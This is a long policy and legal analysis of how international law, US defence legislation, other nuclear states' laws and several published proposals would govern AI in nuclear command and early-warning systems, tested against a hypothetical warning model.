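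Proof would still be difficult, though an old ICJ case helps a little. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters. The Court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania had exclusive control of the area, and held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships. A state that cannot inspect a rival's command system could ask to rely on similar evidence. The Court ordered Albania to pay about £844,000 in 1949, but the two countries did not settle the matter until the 1990s.

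A treaty should also specify which states may complain of a breach. Under the 2001 articles, a state that has suffered no particular injury can still demand an end to a breach if the duty protects a collective interest. The treaty could state that each party owes its duties to all the others. Mexico could then object to a Russian program without showing that Russian missiles were aimed at Mexico.

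### The Marshall Islands cases

The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. They may consent for a single case, in a treaty, or through a general declaration made in advance. These routes gave the Marshall Islands little help in its cases against nuclear powers.

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed claims at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states, arguing that they had failed to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had general declarations in force accepting the court's jurisdiction. The other six would have had to agree to be sued, and none did.

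The three remaining cases ended in October 2016 without a ruling on disarmament. The Court held that it had no dispute to decide, because the three governments could not have known beforehand that the Marshall Islands specifically opposed their conduct. The Marshall Islands had relied mainly on its statement at a conference in Mexico in February 2014 that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. The majority found this too general, and Britain had not attended the conference. The vote was nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the President's casting vote decided it.

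Several dissenting judges thought the majority's test too formal, since the lawsuit had made the disagreement obvious. A future claimant could meet the test by first sending a detailed complaint, which might describe the forbidden software, cite the duty and ask for a reply. This would have been easy to do in 2013, but the nuclear powers have since removed most of the opportunity to bring such a case.

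In February 2017 Britain amended its declaration to exclude disputes related to nuclear weapons unless China, France, Russia and the United States have also consented to the Court's jurisdiction and are taking part in the same case. The next month Pakistan replaced its declaration with one that excludes matters of national security. India excludes disputes connected with hostilities or self-defence, and also disputes with other Commonwealth members. It used the Commonwealth exclusion to defeat a claim by Pakistan after an Indian fighter shot down a Pakistani naval aircraft in 1999. France, Israel and the United States withdrew their general declarations in the 1970s and 1980s, France while it was defending its nuclear tests and the United States while Nicaragua was suing it. Russia and North Korea have never made one, and China's present government does not recognise the one it inherited.

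A new treaty could include a clause sending disputes to the ICJ. The nuclear powers would probably strike it out or attach reservations, as China, India and the United States did to the equivalent clause in the Genocide Convention. The General Assembly could also ask the Court for an advisory opinion on AI in NC3, and it would not need the nuclear-armed states' consent to do so. In July 2025 the Court answered such a request on climate change and set out in some detail the care that states must take to prevent serious harm. An opinion on NC3 could similarly set out the care they must take with untested warning software. It would not be binding, but it would give defence ministry lawyers something more precise to cite than they have now.

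### The veto

If a state wins at the ICJ and the losing state ignores the judgment, the winner may go to the Security Council, which can decide on measures to enforce it. After Nicaragua won its case against the United States in 1986, it asked the Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council makes recommendations on settling it peacefully, but not when the Council votes on sanctions or force. Any P5 member can therefore block punishment for its own breaches.

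India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have no veto in the UN Security Council, though a permanent member may use its veto to protect them. The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea from 2006 onwards, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

Diplomats found a way around the veto in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. After a complaint, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A similar procedure in a treaty on NC3 could work against a state without a veto. But the P5 would have to approve it in advance, and they are unlikely to approve one that applies to themselves.

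### Commanders who relied on a machine

Criminal law applies to individuals, so it could in theory deter a general more than a claim against his country would. Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, a commander is guilty if he knew or should have known that his subordinates were committing war crimes and did not take reasonable steps to stop or punish them. The doctrine fits AI badly because a program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If no human under the commander has committed one either, he cannot be guilty of failing to stop or punish it.

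Prosecutors would have to charge the person who gave the order. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes either. A president who launches because of a false alarm intends the launch and knows that many civilians will die. But he also believes he is answering an attack, which would probably defeat a charge of aggression. A charge of war crimes would depend more on the targets, because deliberately attacking civilians is a crime whether or not the alarm was real.

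Judges have long been lenient towards misinformed commanders. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948, judging him on the situation as it honestly appeared to him rather than as it was.

This standard is fair to a frightened person, but it can also excuse a commander who relies on a poor AI warning. If his screen shows an attack with 97 per cent confidence, he has a strong defence, even if that figure means very little. If the screen also shows that the last thousand alerts were false, he will find it much harder to claim that he honestly believed this one. A treaty rule on displaying error rates would therefore affect criminal liability as well as the commander's decision.

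The more blameworthy person may be an official who knew that the software often raised false alarms and removed the second sensor anyway. That looks like recklessness, which is generally not enough for a conviction under the Rome Statute. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in a case about shelling civilians in Sarajevo, but there soldiers had attacked civilians. Nobody can prosecute the official for a war crime before a launch, because none has happened yet.

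The International Criminal Court's jurisdiction is also limited. Britain and France are its only nuclear-armed members, and France declared when it joined that the war crimes article covers only conventional weapons. The Court can also try nationals of other states for crimes committed on the territory of a member, or of a country that has accepted its jurisdiction without joining. Ukraine had done the latter when the Court issued a warrant for President Putin in 2023, and he is still in office.

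A treaty could instead require each party to punish certain acts under its own law, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The crime would be installing the forbidden program or falsifying its test records, so a prosecutor would not have to wait for a war. But a government that had ordered the breach would be unlikely to prosecute the people who carried it out. Parties might use such a law more readily against officers who had cut corners without permission. India's response to its accidental missile launch into Pakistan in 2022 suggests this. India dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure, but did not agree to the joint investigation that Pakistan wanted.

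### What the other parties can do themselves

Most arms control treaties leave enforcement to the parties, who usually start by raising complaints in a private commission. One of the more successful complaints concerned an early-warning radar. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could help guide a missile defence. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Soviet officials insisted that it was for tracking objects in space.

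The two sides argued about the radar for six years, partly in the treaty's commission. The United States did not suspend or leave the treaty, but it refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar was a violation, and his government agreed to take it down. This is an encouraging precedent for a rule on NC3, but the United States had photographs of the radar and would have found it much harder to complain about a program inside the radar's computers.

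If talks fail, the law of treaties allows a stronger response to a *material breach*. This is a breach that repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. The other party to a bilateral treaty may suspend or end it. In a treaty with many parties, a state may suspend its performance if the breach radically changes the position of every party. The International Law Commission had disarmament treaties in mind when it drafted that rule. Many arms control treaties also allow a party to withdraw, typically after a few months' notice, if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

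Suspension and withdrawal work through reciprocity, which suits missiles much better than software. If Russia builds forbidden missiles, the United States can threaten to build its own, which Russia would not want. If Russia lets a program decide when to launch, the equivalent American threat is to do the same. That would make both countries less safe, and Russia might not believe the threat, because American officials say they do not want such a system. The threat is more credible for warning software, which a government could want for its own sake, but carrying it out would still increase the danger that the treaty was meant to reduce.

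States can also take *countermeasures*, which means temporarily ignoring a duty they owe the offender in order to make it comply. Countermeasures must be proportionate and as far as possible reversible, and they may not involve force. In June 2023, after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the United States stopped reporting the status and location of its missiles and revoked Russian inspectors' visas, steps it described as lawful and reversible. It kept notifying Russia of its own missile launches, since a surprise launch could have caused a false alarm.

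That distinction would be worth writing into a treaty on NC3. The parties could agree in advance that launch notices, hotlines and incident reports continue whatever happens, and that a party in breach loses something else it values, such as access to shared test results or relief from export controls on advanced chips. A government could then punish a breach without putting its own population at greater risk.

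### Section 1638 and the power of the purse

National law can apply directly to programmers, generals and budget officers, which international law seldom does. The United States has gone further than the other nuclear-armed states in discussing a national law on AI and nuclear weapons, but it has enacted only modest measures.

Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024, makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" (quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*). The safeguards include the way weapons function, the checks that show an order is genuine, and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, interprets it as allowing AI in early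 warning and strategic communications (*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*).

Section 1638, on human control of nuclear weapons, has a heading that begins "Sense of Congress", a phrase Congress uses for opinions, and its operative word is "should". American courts do not usually treat such language as creating duties. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that a "bill of rights" in a federal disability law expressed only a preference, because Congress had not clearly imposed an obligation. An officer who ignored section 1638 would face no penalty under it. The Center for AI Policy therefore overstates the section when it says that it directs that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control", as does Encode when it says that the section "ensures" human control over the final authorisation. Committee members can still quote the section at hearings, and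 Pentagon lawyers can use it to interpret vaguer rules.

A ban on spending is much stronger. In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal money for using an autonomous weapons system not under "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or select targets for one. The bill defined this as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use. It expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

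Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, supports the bill but calls such a law essential but not sufficient. She describes it as requiring human oversight of every process that informs or executes a launch, but its funding ban applies only to fully autonomous systems. A warning program that leaves the decision to a president is not fully autonomous, so the ban would not stop its funding. Guerra also sees the bill as a way to reassure China without first negotiating with it. A public statute is better evidence of intent than a speech, though Chinese officials could not see whether the Pentagon was obeying it.

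A spending ban gets its force from the Constitution, which lets officials spend only what Congress has appropriated, and from the Antideficiency Act. An official who knowingly breaks that act risks dismissal and up to two years in prison, though prosecutors appear never to have used the criminal penalty. The ban works mainly because Pentagon lawyers and budget officers check contracts against it and refuse to approve any that break it. These checks happen years before anyone could use the system, which is the right time for a rule on NC3 to apply.

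Even a small breach can have consequences. In 2011 Congress barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral activities with China. The office spent about $3,500 hosting Chinese officials, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that the science office had violated both the ban and the Antideficiency Act. Nobody was likely to go to prison over this, but the finding was public and embarrassing. Auditors would need much more access to discover a forbidden program in a classified nuclear budget.

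### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Congress put nearly two dozen AI provisions into the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe two that show how such rules could work for NC3. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons, and to give its reasons in an unclassified notice. Section 1533 requires a common method for assessing AI models, with assessments of all major systems by January 2028. But a system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, which could easily exclude a program that advises a handful of officers in a nuclear command centre.

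Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act on March 17, 2026. The bill would forbid using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. AIP's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors for it.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of June 2 goes further and would bar AI from targeting nuclear weapons as well as launching them, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) describes a less absolute rule, in which AI can support human judgment on nuclear targeting but cannot replace it. Designated people would need documented authority and a practical ability to override the system or shut it down. A program that proposes targets for an officer to approve would be illegal under the first description but legal under the second. *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* quotes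 a critic, González, who thinks it misleading to suggest that the proposed legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act on June 10. The draft prohibits the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but not for nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Most of the text on AI came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it into the base text. Slotkin told NOTUS that its inclusion there means there is bipartisan agreement (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*).

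Other parts of the Senate draft may be more useful than the ban. They would require military AI systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the systems work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the tests might achieve little.

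The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9, with Gillibrand and Slotkin among those against (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet*, 2026). The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The House committee's text would have the Pentagon update its policy on autonomous weapons within a year. Basumallik and colleagues write that the new policy would need procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force.

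The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a later text, is dated December 8, 2026 and provides for a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. The Senate committee's launch ban becomes law only if both chambers pass it and the President signs it. Until then, no American statute appears to forbid giving the launch decision to a program. Most existing safeguards are executive policy, which a president can change quickly. On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

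### The objection from presidential authority

The Constitution makes the President commander in chief, and some lawyers argue that Congress may not tell him how to conduct a war. On this view, a statute that barred him from using a particular command system in a nuclear crisis would be unconstitutional. Executive branch lawyers have been willing to reject limits set by Congress. In 2011 they advised that the ban on spending for activities with China could not apply to the President's diplomacy, so the science office thought it could go ahead.

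The Constitution gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and to make rules for their government and regulation, and Congress already uses these powers on nuclear forces. An existing law forbids the Pentagon to reduce the number of deployed land-based missiles below 400 and limits lowering their alert level. The Senate committee's draft would reinforce both restrictions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, whose *FY 2027 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a similar provision in the House bill. If Congress can require missiles to stay on alert, it can presumably also forbid letting a computer program fire them. The same provisions could hinder a treaty, though, because lowering alert levels is one of the simplest ways to give a president more time.

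A narrow ban on delegation also protects the President's authority. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) makes this argument, saying the launch decision "should remain solely with the Commander in Chief". The argument is less convincing if a president wants to delegate. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. A future president might want a machine as a last resort for the same reason, and Guerra notes that worries about whether American forces could survive a first strike might revive the idea of an American "dead hand". A ban would stop that president from delegating the decision to a machine, but would still allow the president to designate human successors.

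A wider ban on AI in targeting or decision support would face a stronger objection, because it would limit the advice a president can receive in a war. Congress could weaken that objection by regulating what the Pentagon buys and tests in peacetime.

Courts would probably not settle the question. A member of Congress usually cannot sue merely because the executive has ignored a statute, and judges avoid disputes about military command. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a suit by the Marshall Islands against the United States over disarmament, partly because it thought disarmament negotiations were a matter for the political branches. So even an American rule depends on Congress for enforcement, and Congress usually enforces its rules by withholding money, sometimes in small amounts. The Senate committee's draft would withhold 15 per cent of the Air Force Secretary's travel funds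 until the Air Force delivers an overdue strategy for maintaining its older missiles. Congress could do the same to an official who failed to deliver test results for a warning program.

### Law in the other eight states

A government uses doctrine to tell officers what it intends, and it can usually rewrite that doctrine without anyone else's approval. Law is harder to change, at least where parliament is independent. Much less is publicly known about the law on nuclear command in the other eight nuclear-armed states, and some of them may have secret rules.

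| State | Public legal basis for nuclear orders | Type of text |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | The President decides, under the nuclear deterrence policy of November 2024 | Presidential decree |
| China | The Central Military Commission directs the armed forces; no known public law covers nuclear orders | Constitution |
| France | The President gives the order and the chief of the defence staff has it carried out | Decree of 1996, now in the Defence Code |
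| United Kingdom | The Prime Minister acts under the royal prerogative, the Crown's traditional powers | No statute |
| India | A political council under the Prime Minister authorises use | Cabinet resolution of 2003 |
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, under the Prime Minister, controls nuclear weapons | Act of 2010 |
| Israel | Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons | No known public law |
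| North Korea | The head of state has sole command | Law of 2022 |

None of these texts appears to regulate AI. The European Union's AI Act applies in France but excludes systems used only for military or defence purposes. The French decree at least identifies the person who must give the order, so an officer who received one from a program could point out that it did not come from the President. But a French government could change the decree without a vote in parliament, and Britain has no statute that a prime minister would need to change.

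Pakistan's act is probably the best foundation for a binding national rule, because it already creates a body with legal control over the weapons. Pakistan's parliament could add a sentence forbidding that body to delegate a launch decision to software. It is unclear whether this would restrain the army, which has long dominated nuclear policy.

North Korea's 2022 nuclear law is the only known national law that suggests a nuclear strike could be automated. If an attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. It does not specify whether people or machines would carry out the plan, so either officers with sealed orders or a system like the Soviet Perimeter could satisfy it. North Korea would probably have to amend this law before it could accept a treaty requiring a person to decide after the attack, and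 its government has given no sign of wanting to.

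## The proposals, tested against one case

A government that gives up something useful will usually want its rivals to give it up too, but a national law binds only one government. Most proposals on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) therefore address several states at once. They range from a code of 15 rules to a single sentence in a declaration, and the easiest way to compare them is to ask how each would apply to the same system.

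Suppose a nuclear-armed state installs a trained model in its early-warning centre. The model analyses satellite and radar data, ranks possible missile launches by how likely they are to be real, and recommends three responses, with its top recommendation first. An officer reads the results to the president, who is free to refuse and alone gives the order. There has been no false alarm yet, and no other government knows about the model. Would this system breach the proposed text? If so, who would find out, and what would follow?

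No state is known to run exactly this system. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that armed forces are adopting AI quickly but not for nuclear decisions, and that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to delegate those decisions. In China, for example, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine will soon give the order, but in the imaginary case the president still decides whether to launch. Kimball quotes the commander of American nuclear forces saying in October 2024 that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage", which is roughly the purpose of a model that ranks warnings.

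### Crawford's draft code

Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney, has written the most complete of these proposals. Her code of conduct has 15 rules of a sentence or two, each with a commentary on how to carry it out. Six restate states' existing legal obligations on the use of force, the conduct of war, targeting, training, unlawful orders and neutrality. The other nine describe good practice. She wants states with and without nuclear weapons to adopt the code voluntarily.

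The six legal rules affect the test case only slightly. Under the first, a state should write down what it treats as an armed attack and whether it claims a right to use force against an imminent one. A model that ranks warnings needs some version of that definition, so the state's lawyers and programmers would have to agree on one. If the model produces options in seconds, the legal advisers Crawford wants at every stage could examine them properly only while engineers were building the model. A state that never consulted a legal adviser would be ignoring the commentary on rule 4, although the rule itself requires only training.

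Rule 7 requires an accountable national command authority and the involvement of two people in every launch decision and every step of carrying it out. The test state breaks this rule because its president decides alone. The United States breaks it too, and would have to end the president's sole authority before it could say it followed the code. The breach doesn't involve the software, so the test state could comply with rule 7 by giving its defence minister a vote, without changing the model.

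A second person would add less protection against a false alarm if both officials relied on the same briefing. Suppose each has an even chance of recognising a false alarm. If they judge independently, both will be fooled only a quarter of the time. If they listen to the same officer reading from the same screen, they will tend to be fooled together, and the chance of that moves back towards a half. Crawford's main aim is to stop one person who has gone rogue, and for that purpose the two can share a screen. To protect against a bad warning as well, the rule would have to require that the second person be briefed by staff who had read the sensor data without the model.

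The commentary also advises against replacing either person with AI "at present", so the test state could not count the model as its second vote.

Under Rule 14, which deals with AI directly, NC3 systems should always employ humans "on the decision chain", and states should not leave a launch decision to AI software. The test state follows this rule because it has an officer and a president on the chain, and the president decides. That is odd given Crawford's stated purpose, which is to avoid false positives. Her example is the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when Petrov had to decide whether to believe a warning, not whether to launch. The test state has given much of the work of judging warnings to a model.

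On a broader reading, the decision chain could begin with the satellites, because Crawford counts detection, warning and attack assessment among the critical functions of NC3. A state might then need a person at every link. The wording does not clearly require this, and even if it did, the test state could point to the officer who reads out the ranking as that person. An amendment could fix the problem by requiring a person to assess the sensor readings before seeing the model's assessment.

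Two rules that do not mention AI might restrict the model more. Rule 9 keeps NC3 communications on systems that conventional forces do not share. If the model drew on the army's ordinary intelligence network, the test state would arguably break this rule. Under Rule 13, states should spread technology essential to NC3 no further than they must, because a hacker could study one copy to attack another. This rule seems to cover a commercial model that the army also uses for logistics. However, the commentary refers to software "unique" to NC3, and a commercial model is also used elsewhere.

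The remaining rules of good practice keep nuclear weapons away from command posts and warning sites, provide for a secure hotline, and protect each state's high command and NC3 from attack. Rule 12 would even prohibit countermeasures against another state's NC3, which are one possible response to a breach.

### The Hague Code and the missing monitor

Rule 15 would create a body to monitor whether states follow the code. Crawford compares it to the arrangements for the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, her model for the whole project.

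Governments adopted the Hague Code in 2002 as a political commitment. By Crawford's count, 144 states have subscribed. They promise to give notice before launching a ballistic missile or a space rocket, and to report each year on their missile policies and how many missiles of each general class they launched. France, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have subscribed, but China, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records that China tested a missile in the Pacific in July 2026, its third such test since the 1980s. China had no duty under the code to announce any of these tests.

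Subscribers have not followed the code consistently. In 2008, Russia temporarily stopped sending launch notices, complaining that the United States was not sending any. The United States began sending them only in about 2010. Some subscribers fail to file their yearly declarations, and the code has no penalty for this.

Crawford describes the Missile Technology Control Regime as the body that monitors the Hague Code, which seems to be a mistake. The regime is a separate group of 35 governments that coordinate their controls on missile exports. Its members began the work that led to the code, but they have no power to check who follows it, and no other body monitors it. Austria collects the notices and passes them on, and the subscribers meet once a year. Rule 15 therefore calls for stronger oversight than the Hague Code, its model, has ever had, but it doesn't settle who would sit on the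 monitoring body or what that body could ask to see.

The lack of a monitor matters less for missiles, because satellites can detect a launch. But a monitoring body with no right to enter the test state's warning centre would learn about the model only from the state's own report or a leak.

Even then, breaking a rule of good practice would have no legal consequences in itself. But the code could help define the vague customary duty of due diligence, a legal effect that Crawford does not spell out. If five or six nuclear-armed governments publicly adopted the same list of good practice, a court could measure the others against it. A state that let one unchecked model assess its warnings would then find it harder to argue that it had been careful, at least if rule 14 had been amended first.

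Crawford suggests that the members of the missile export regime sponsor the code. They include Russia and the United States but not China, and the code needs all three, so another sponsor would probably be better.

### A framework for the P5

The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) addresses the test case more directly. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, wrote it with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. The framework grew out of meetings between 2022 and 2024 among experts from the P5 countries.

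The framework would allow the model, because it accepts AI as a decision-support tool as long as AI does not replace human judgement. One condition is that if the AI is "probabilistic", as trained models generally are, people need another source of input to compare it with. Another is that states should keep a physical separation, or air gap, between the launch command and the systems for warning and decision support. Operators should also be able to get an explanation of the model's conclusions.

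Whether the test state complies depends on how it built the rest of its system. If the president receives only the model's ranking, the state fails the first condition. If a radar crew reports separately and the launch computer is not connected to the model, the state meets the first two conditions, though the ranking the president receives may still put a nuclear strike first.

The word "another" is too loose. The framework recommends research on redundant algorithms trained on different datasets, and a government could count a second program as its second source even if both programs used data from the same satellite. A treaty would have to require that the second source be a different kind of sensor.

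Probably only the state's own auditors would know if it had failed. The framework provides for regular national inspections, but describes checking compliance between countries as particularly difficult and leaves transparency for "a distant future". In the meantime, the five governments would publish their doctrines on AI, agree on test standards and bring senior military leaders together every two years. A new intergovernmental agency, with no power to inspect, would recommend common standards and tests, starting with training courses if governments objected to anything more.

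The agreement would be a declaration by the five leaders, so a breach would have only political consequences. The two organisations suggest that the UN Security Council could endorse it. Endorsement alone would not create a legal duty, but the Council can bind all UN members, as it did in 2004 when it required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. The P5 could in theory impose their AI rules on India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan in the same way. Those four would surely resent rules they had no part in writing, especially since the P5 could veto any action against themselves.

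The most serious weakness of a P5 framework is that it leaves out India and Pakistan. Their warning times are so short that they may be more tempted than anyone to use a model that works faster than people. Under the framework, the five would agree first and then extend their agreement to every nuclear-armed state. That could take a long time, and India has never accepted a special legal status for the P5.

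Another doubt is whether these five states would keep to a declaration. The framework presents it as a follow-up to their joint statement of January 3, 2022, on avoiding nuclear war. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. But much of the framework does not depend on trust. An air gap, for example, protects the state that installs it whatever its rivals do.

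### What Washington and Beijing might accept

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* contains proposals for only two countries. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published them in September 2026. Both have taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

Jiang proposes red lines against AI that independently decides to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacks nuclear command systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The test state crosses neither line. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

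That definition would decide the test case, and nobody has written it. Participants in the dialogue have been slow to define even basic terms. They keep two parallel glossaries, one by American experts and one by Chinese experts. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gained nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or its strategically important infrastructure. This rule might protect the test state's model, though it would not restrict how the model is used. A hostile program that altered radar data could make the model rank an imaginary attack first, and the president would have minutes to work out whether a rival government had ordered the interference.

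Jiang's other proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that a strange event was an accident or was still under investigation. Critics doubt that anyone would answer. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has written that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days.

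A missile would arrive long before that. The two governments could partly solve this by agreeing on the messages beforehand, so a duty officer could report a fault without asking anyone what to say. The officer would still need standing permission to send the message, which Beijing might not give.

Neither government has endorsed these proposals, but Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on something similar in Washington that month. According to both governments' accounts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries would hold a regular dialogue and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents involving AI (which the White House now calls "super intelligence"). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But the two-day summit produced no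 formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, meant to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. She advises against judging it as arms control, because it has no means of verification or enforcement and does not limit what either country can build. The channel may still be too vague to build confidence, because the sentences the two governments published do not define an incident. If the test state's model ranked a piece of space debris as a likely attack and an officer caught the mistake, the government could decide there was nothing to report.

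Officials planned to exchange testing methods at the next round of the dialogue, in Shenzhen in November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could at least help each side judge how carefully the other tests its models. After Trump and Xi also met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The test state would easily meet this standard, since both the officer and the president are involved.

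### Two calls for a treaty

Greene's March 2023 article for Lawfare was one of the earlier proposals for a binding agreement. He wants the P5 to lead talks among the nuclear-armed states on banning research and development of semi-autonomous and fully autonomous nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China would talk first, and if they found enough common ground, a summit with Britain and France would follow.

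Greene's two most extreme examples are a weapon that finds and fires on targets without human approval, and one that fires by itself after a human has chosen the target. The test state has neither. But he calls the Soviet Perimeter system semi-autonomous, although a designated official was supposed to make the final decision. If software that detects an attack and leaves the order to a person counts as semi-autonomous, the test state may be in breach. Greene does not define the term precisely enough to settle this.

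A ban on research would apply before any government had a system to give up, but it would be extremely hard to check. Greene cites the nuclear test ban as a precedent. The 1963 treaty banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from far away, but it left scientists free to design new bombs. Other countries could not detect research on a warning model from a distance, and much of that research resembles work on any program that finds patterns in sensor data. Greene's proposal includes no method of verification and no consequence for a breach.

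Greene expects readers to object that Russia, China and the West are too hostile to agree on anything. He replies that the United States and the Soviet Union made major nuclear agreements despite deep distrust. That is true, but most of those agreements concerned things each side could see. His ban would have a better chance if it covered test flights in which no person gives the order, although other countries would see only the missiles, not who or what had launched them.

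The most recent call for a treaty is the Rome Declaration of July 2026, which the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly published as *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). More than 200 people attended the assembly, including Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and specialists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026). The participants adopted the declaration themselves, so it binds no government.

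The declaration opposes letting an automated system make the final decision to launch, but the test state does not let one do so. It also calls for a treaty "prohibiting the reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, to maintain "meaningful human control". It does not define either phrase or propose a forum for the negotiations.

In criminal law, a person is usually reckless if he knows about a serious risk and takes it without a good reason. If a treaty used the word in that sense, the outcome of the test case would depend on what officials knew when they installed the model. They would have been reckless if engineers had warned them that it often mistook debris for missiles, but if nobody had tested it for debris, they would perhaps have been only careless, and the treaty would not apply. A government could therefore protect itself by not asking about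 the risks. The evidence of what it knew would also be in secret files.

Unlike an outright ban, a treaty against "reckless" uses of AI could allow software that makes accidents less likely. But every government will describe its own use as careful, so the word seems weak on its own. A drafter could add a list of acts that always count as reckless, such as installing a warning model without an independent test or relying on one kind of sensor. The test state might then be in clear breach, regardless of what its officials knew.

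The declaration also urges states to lower alert levels, extend decision time and abandon launch on warning. These steps would help the president in the test case more than any definition would, because he could wait to see whether the warning was real. But they would require nuclear-armed states to change their strategies, which is probably harder than agreeing on software.

### Hotlines, notices and reviews

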